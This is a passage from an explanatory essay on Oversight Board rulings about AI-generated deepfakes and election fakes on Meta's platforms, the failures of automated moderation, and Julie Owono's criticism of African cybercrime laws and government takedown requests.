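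Meta's ban on such images was hard to find. It prohibited "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and appeared in its rules on bullying. The RATI Foundation, an Indian group that helps victims get AI-made sexual images removed, had never heard of it. The Board asked Meta to move the ban to its policy on adult sexual exploitation, replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and replace "photoshop" with a broader term.

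The Board also wanted Meta to treat AI generation or manipulation as a sign that the person shown had not consented, even if the image was commercial or did not come from a private setting. It accepted that Meta might occasionally remove an image the person had agreed to. It rejected a broader presumption that all intimate images lacked consent, because Meta would then remove too much legitimate content.

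### A woman who was not famous

MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026) reported on 23 June that the Oversight Board had ordered Meta to remove a sexualised deepfake of a private individual. The Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* describes the post as an eight-second Instagram video from September 2025. It showed a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the video the next day and two users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. One of the users appealed to Meta without success and then to the Board, saying the video impersonated a friend without her consent.

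Meta's specialists then decided to leave the video up for adults only. The company said they had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the video herself. Meta admitted that it would have removed the video if she had. But she had already closed her account, which made it hard for her to find and report it.

The Board held that AI-made impersonation of this kind is non-consensual by default. It asked Meta to treat sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign of missing consent, and to give it a separate category in reporting forms worldwide. Meta's specialised form was available only in Texas and Florida. The Board also proposed letting users name friends or relatives as "connected accounts" that could report intimate images on their behalf.

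Meta objected to such reports because it could not verify them and might remove content that consenting adults had shared. Naming trusted people in advance reduces that risk, but it would not have helped a woman with no account. Some Board members therefore wanted any Meta user who recognised a person without an account to be able to report the content. That would have covered this case, but with a greater risk of false claims.

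Almost two years after the first decision, Meta had carried out little of it. In 2025 it added AI-made images to its rule on non-consensual intimate imagery, but it still did not treat AI generation as a sign of missing consent. It did not expect to replace the word "derogatory" and was still working on replacing "photoshop". WITNESS, on whose board Owono sits, had urged the Board to repeat its 2024 recommendations because Meta had left many of them undone.

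Governments had begun to set deadlines for removing such images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notification. Meta's system had closed the Indian complaint after the same length of time, without anyone reading it.

### How automated moderation goes wrong

In all three cases of sexual imagery, a user appealed to Meta and no human reviewed the appeal. The Oversight Board had examined the systems behind such failures in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, which a working group of its members wrote in September 2024.

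Software now makes most moderation decisions. The simplest tools follow fixed rules, such as flagging posts that contain certain words. Classifiers, which learn patterns from examples, estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, how serious the violation would be and how far the post may spread. The system then leaves the post up, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer.

Meta can make removal more aggressive by lowering the confidence threshold at which its classifiers remove a post. It did this for posts from Israel and Gaza after the war began in October 2023, and removed many that broke no rule. One was a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Software removed it and rejected the user's appeal without human involvement.

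Matching banks cause a different kind of error by repeating one person's mistake. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, and the system removed copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta kept the cartoon in the bank until the Board took the case. Banks are also of limited use against deepfakes, because they recognise only known images and anyone can generate a new one.

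Classifiers often miss context. One removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top. After the Board's ruling, Meta improved its detection of such text, and in one 30-day period in 2023 this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. The software also missed a Polish post that urged transgender people to kill themselves, because the user had expressed the message through a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag.

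One remedy is to let users explain their posts when they appeal. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals, and eight in ten users who appealed chose a new option to give context. A third of those who gave context said the post was a joke. This shows demand for the option, but the Board did not report how often the explanations led Meta to a better decision.

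The errors are likely to be worse in languages with little training data. Developers hope a model can apply what it learns from English to other languages. The Oversight Board doubted that a model trained mainly on machine-translated English would understand cultural references or humour in Amharic, which tens of millions of Ethiopians speak. It urged companies not to rely on tests in English or on averages that English dominates. If 95% of the test posts were in English and the rest in Amharic, a system that classified 95% of the English posts correctly but only 60% of the Amharic ones would still score about 93% overall.

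The Board also recommended that platforms tell users whether a person or a machine had removed their post, consult human rights experts while designing new tools, and give researchers around the world access to data.

Owono has raised the same concern about unequal errors under her own name, writing in her Oversight Board profile that moderation failures tend to hurt people who are already marginalised, including speakers of lower-resource languages, users in conflict zones, and journalists and activists facing coordinated harassment. Her Stanford project included a role for African civil society groups in detection, which went further than the Board's proposal to let outside researchers check the results.

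In 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI for moderation, in languages that account for 98% of what people speak online. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could bring significant benefits if it met its goals, including fewer wrongful removals. However, the 98% figure describes coverage, and a system can cover Amharic while making many more mistakes in it than in English.

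## 2025 and 2026: labels that fail and political speech in Africa

Meta began labelling misleading fakes in 2024 instead of deleting them. Over the next two years, the Oversight Board found that the labels were often missing, even from posts that users had reported. In the same period, Owono warned mainly about African governments that prosecute their critics under cybercrime laws and platforms that silence critics at a government's request.

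### A recording before the vote in Iraqi Kurdistan

Less than two weeks before Iraqi Kurdistan's parliamentary election of 20 October 2024, a news outlet with about four million Facebook followers posted a two-minute audio clip. The Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP), one of the region's two main parties, funds the outlet. The caption presented the clip as a conversation between Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers who lead the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan. In it, two men discuss how to secure at least 30 seats and "get rid" of 11 others that supposedly help the KDP.

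The post drew about 200,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*. Two users reported it as misinformation, and Meta closed both reports without human review. A system for detecting posts likely to go viral also flagged it, but Meta decided it was not spreading fast enough to need a reviewer. When one of the users appealed, Meta rejected the appeal based on a classifier's score.

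Meta's election team then found three other posts with the same audio, with a combined total of more than 1.5 million views. Meta asked a news organisation outside the region and a member of its Trusted Partners network of civil society groups and researchers whether the audio was real. They cited stilted dialogue, disjointed background sound and the ratings of AI detection tools as evidence that it was fake. This evidence was good but not conclusive, and the Board called the clip "likely manipulated".

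Meta uses its High Risk label to tell users that content "may have been" digitally created or altered, and its High Risk AI label to state that someone used AI.

Meta labelled the three posts it had found but not the one users had reported. It said that if it labelled every copy, it might also label posts that debunked the audio. The reported post did not debunk anything, and Meta had already labelled the same clip elsewhere on the outlet's pages. On 19 June 2025, eight months after the election, the Board ordered Meta to label the post and called Meta's selective approach "incoherent and unjustifiable".

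The case also showed that Meta still could not automatically detect AI-made audio or video. The company told the Board that it could automatically identify and label only still images, using data that AI tools embed in the files.

Even a correctly labelled post would have served many local voters badly. Facebook users can choose Sorani Kurdish as their language, but Meta had not translated the label into it. Meta also had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers during the election. The label does not reduce a post's reach. Meta sometimes warns people who reshare labelled content, but the warning did not work for Facebook reels, the format of this post.

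Meta replied in *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025) that whenever it applies a High Risk label, it now considers banking the content, which means storing it so that identical copies can be found and labeled too. It sensibly exempts posts that clearly condemn or debunk the fake, but a person or an automated system must still read the caption to identify them, which is harder in languages that Meta's systems handle poorly. Meta offered its labels in more than 70 languages and promised to work on the rest, but did not commit to adding Sorani.

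### A fake strike on Haifa

On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke. The footage was labelled, in text over the image, as live from Haifa in northern Israel. The video was AI-generated, and the user who posted it was in the Philippines. It received more than 700,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

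Six users reported the video a total of nine times, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. Meta's software sent it to outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never reached it because Meta refers more posts than they can check. The news agency Agence France-Presse had rated a very similar TikTok video as false. Meta extends such ratings only to identical and nearly identical posts, and the added text may have prevented a match.

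Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply a High Risk label, and only after someone refers a post to them. They did not examine the Haifa video until the Board had selected the case, and then decided against a label because too much time had passed for one to be useful.

The Board ruled on 10 March 2026 that Meta should have applied the High Risk AI label. It did not think Meta should have removed the video, since the video was unlikely to contribute to imminent violence. Some members also wanted Meta to reduce the reach of such posts or stop recommending them. They had a good point, since a "false" rating from fact-checkers would have reduced the video's reach, but the High Risk AI label would not have.

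Meta investigated the page only after the Board asked about it. The company found that the page's administrators had misrepresented their identity and used deceptive methods to increase engagement. It disabled three accounts, which removed the page and the video. The page had been eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars programme. The original post no longer existed when the Board ruled, so the Board's binding order could affect only copies.

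Acting against deceptive accounts means nobody has to judge each video. But it could harm activists who hide their names from a hostile government, because they too may break rules on authentic identity. Meta would need to distinguish these activists from fake news businesses.

### Content Credentials and a separate rule

The Board made seven recommendations in the Haifa case. It asked Meta to write a separate Community Standard (Meta's term for its published rules) for AI-generated content, covering labels, the duty to disclose AI use, and records of where content came from. It also asked for clearer ways to send content from automated systems and ordinary reviewers to the policy teams, so that Meta could apply High Risk labels much more often.

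A third proposal concerned Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching data to a file to record its origin and whether AI was used. Meta helps steer the coalition behind the standard, but the Board cited a study in which only some of the images and videos made with Meta's own AI tools carried the credentials and received proper labels. The Board asked Meta to attach the credentials whenever its tools create content, add invisible watermarks, and show the information clearly to users.

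Credentials help most when the creator is honest. Some AI tools do not attach them, and a user can strip them from a file before posting it, so a file without credentials may be real or fake. If viewers came to expect credentials, they might distrust genuine footage of police violence from a phone that did not support the standard.

Labeling a video as AI-generated can also mislead viewers about whether the event it shows happened. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared footage of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the footage likely to be AI-generated, but the attack had happened. An AI label would have been accurate, though viewers might have taken it to mean that there had been no attack.

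Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS said Meta's response would determine whether the ruling had any real impact. Meta replied on 8 May 2026. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair Khaled Mansour reported that the company had refused to create a separate standard. Meta said its existing crisis procedures already met the Board's request that it stop relying solely on outside partners to flag dangerous misinformation. It described three recommendations, on credentials, detection, and watermarks, as partly implemented. It was still assessing whether it could apply High Risk labels more often and publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use.

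Mansour called the refusal a missed opportunity and said partial measures were not good enough. He argued that Meta's crisis procedures, which depend partly on lists of harmful claims prepared before expected events, were too slow for unexpected crises. He noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years. By his count, Meta had fully or partly implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021.

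The refusal probably matters less than the delay over High Risk labels. A working route to the policy teams might have got someone to look at the Haifa video, which a separate set of rules would not have done. In June 2026 the Oversight Board repeated its call for Content Credentials in *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*.

### From Hungary to Scotland

The Board also planned to rule on an apparently AI-made video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, but it ended the review in May 2026 after the user who posted the video deleted it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026). Meta had seen no need for a label because the video seemed comic and was posted five months before the election. The European fact-checking network EFCSN (2026) argued that Meta should label any content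 that poses a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

Disclosure alone may not weaken a fake's message. WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) described a war video that Fidesz, a rival of Magyar's party, posted with a caption saying that the video might be AI but "war is truly horrific". WITNESS read the post as implying that the opposition would lead Hungary into war, a message that does not depend on viewers believing the footage is real.

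On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes of British women. One depicted a Scottish councillor, who had reported the video herself, but no human at Meta reviewed it. A majority of the Board found that the video was hate speech. The Board also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Most members favoured a High Risk AI label. One minority preferred the milder "AI info" label, and another favoured removal because the harm was grave and Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

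The usual case for labels is that, under the three-part test, a platform should not remove a post if a milder measure would work. The second minority's argument shows a weakness in this reasoning, because labels offer little protection if Meta rarely applies them. Removal should therefore be compared with how Meta labels posts in practice.

The other video altered an interview with a young Muslim woman who campaigned on women's health. It showed her claiming an official health role and giving advice on healthy diets while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explained that the company left the video up because its ban on unwanted manipulated images did not cover fabricated conduct. Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026) reported that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases. The Board's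 co-chair Pamela San Martin said people increasingly used deepfakes to drive women out of public debate.

### Owono on the Board as a model for AI

Owono's own appearances in 2025 dealt with AI governance more broadly. In March she joined Ifeoma Ajunwa and Satwik Mishra on the panel *The Crisis or Hope of Global AI Governance?* at the SXSW festival in Texas. SXSW said the panel was about how marginalised communities are working to govern AI while major powers pursue an arms race.

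In June the Oxford Martin School announced a talk by Owono on what people who want to hold AI companies accountable could learn from the Oversight Board. The announcement described the Board as the only outside body that can issue binding decisions to a technology company. Owono planned to critically examine how the Board's rulings had protected human rights and consider the wider implications of giving an outside body this role.

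The Board's record offers some support for the model. Its questions led Meta to investigate the page behind the Haifa video, and its rulings revealed that Meta could not automatically label AI-made audio or video. An AI company might have to disclose similar weaknesses if an outside body could question it about individual complaints.

The Oversight Board model is harder to apply to decisions about how a company builds or releases an AI system. The Board can order Meta to label a post but not to build a better detector. Many of the most important choices at an AI company are closer to building a detector than to labeling a post. An equivalent body would need binding powers over at least some of those choices, or its most important conclusions would only be advice, as the Board's are.

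### Cybercrime laws and government requests

In the August 2026 episode of Africanews Debates, Owono said that Africa had almost 650 million internet users, up from about 450 million ten years earlier. She argued that as more people used the internet to discuss politics and challenge their leaders, governments passed laws giving themselves broader powers to monitor and restrict what people posted. They presented these laws as protection against cybercrime or threats to national security, then used them to arrest critics.

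Owono gave several examples, as Africanews reported. A 2013 law in Côte d'Ivoire criminalizes some online criticism of the president. A 2010 law in Cameroon punishes people who publish information online that they cannot prove. The Cameroonian activist Junior Ngombe was arrested after he used a TikTok livestream to encourage people to vote in the 2025 presidential election. Tanzanian authorities restricted the internet and arrested critics during periods of political tension.

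Cameroon's rule is especially dangerous when fakes are common, because someone who posts a genuine recording of an official may be unable to prove it is genuine. The official could then exploit the liar's dividend by calling the recording fake and having the person who posted it arrested.

Owono also criticised technology companies for complying with government requests, sometimes without enough scrutiny. Meta temporarily restricted the accounts of the Tanzanian activist Maria Sarungi Tsehai after a request linked to the authorities. Owono wanted companies to check whether each request was legal, necessary and proportionate, principles that the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and rights groups, promotes. She asked whether a platform could justify removing a whole account because its owner disagreed with how an election had been run.

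A request based on a repressive law may pass the first part of the test if legality means only that a law exists. Owono's 2022 version of the test was stricter because it required a law that respects human rights. Even when the law is acceptable, a request may fail on necessity or proportionality. A company might, for example, hide one unlawful post in one country and leave the rest of the account alone.

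Companies have a serious reason to comply, because a government can arrest their staff or block their service. A manager may decide that restricting one activist is better than cutting off millions of users. But if companies comply quietly, governments can silence critics one at a time with little political risk. The Oversight Board offers limited help, since its bylaws bar it from reviewing some posts that break national law.

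Owono also criticized the British government, warning that its attempt to access encrypted Apple iCloud data could erode rights in the name of security. She urged African lawmakers to learn how platforms work and to talk directly to the companies they want to regulate.

### Gabon blocks social media

In February 2026 Gabon's media regulator, the High Authority of Communication, ordered restrictions on social media, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It said users kept spreading content that harmed human dignity, promoted hatred and threatened the stability of national institutions. The government called the block temporary and said it wanted to force Meta to negotiate over content moderation and data.

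Internet Without Borders condemned the block on 25 February in a statement that does not quote Owono. The group accepted that curbing hate speech and getting the platforms' attention were legitimate aims. It argued that blocking social media nationwide was disproportionate, especially as the authorities had struggled to show that the posts affected stability. It said the block was hurting small businesses that sold online, students who shared course materials, and digital news outlets. It asked the government to restore access and negotiate with the platforms.

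The government's complaint partly resembled the group's own complaint about Facebook's silence over the president's video in 2019. When a platform neglects a small country, it gives the government there an excuse for heavier measures. But the block cut off citizens who wanted to question the government or correct a rumour, and it did not help them recognise a fake.

### AI-made media in African elections

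The danger of election deepfakes in Africa is real, but its scale is uncertain. During Nigeria's 2023 general election, a fake recording spread on WhatsApp and Facebook in which opposition leaders seemed to plan to compromise the vote. The Kurdish recording a year later had a similar story. Both fakes used only audio and exploited an existing fear of rigging.

The effect of these deepfakes on voters is unknown. The Kurdish audio reached a large audience, but its supposed beneficiary, the KDP, could have won the most seats without it. View counts do not show how many people believed a recording, and people who believed it may already have supported the party that shared it. There is no good evidence so far that a deepfake has decided an African election.

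Distrust of African elections also long predates generative AI. After Kenya's 2022 presidential election, the losing candidate challenged the technology used to run the vote, and the Supreme Court rejected his case for lack of credible evidence. In Nigeria in 2015, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica reportedly exploited hacked private information about the main opposition candidate. A forger can now cheaply produce a recording that fits such suspicions, but the political networks that spread it already existed.

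Older methods are still useful for deceiving people. In a case from outside Africa, someone altered protest footage to include chants supporting the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. About 100,000 users saw it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. The Oversight Board left the post up but said Meta should have given it a High Risk label.

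Southern African election bodies discussed AI's threats and opportunities in December 2025, according to International IDEA's *Report of the Regional Roundtable, Artificial Intelligence in Electoral Processes* (2026). But CIPESA's *A Fresh Continental Resolution Flags Rising Repression* (2026), on a resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, named repression, digital interference and weak legal commitments as the key threats to credible polls in 12 countries. The Institute for Security Studies likewise said election observers had failed to confront the problem of entrenched authoritarian rule.

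This evidence supports Owono's emphasis on state power. Gabon's block affected people across the country, and an arrest can silence a critic whether or not anyone has made a deepfake. But arrests and shutdowns are easier to document than fakes, so the comparison is uneven. A false recording passed around private WhatsApp groups may influence many voters without any researcher hearing it.
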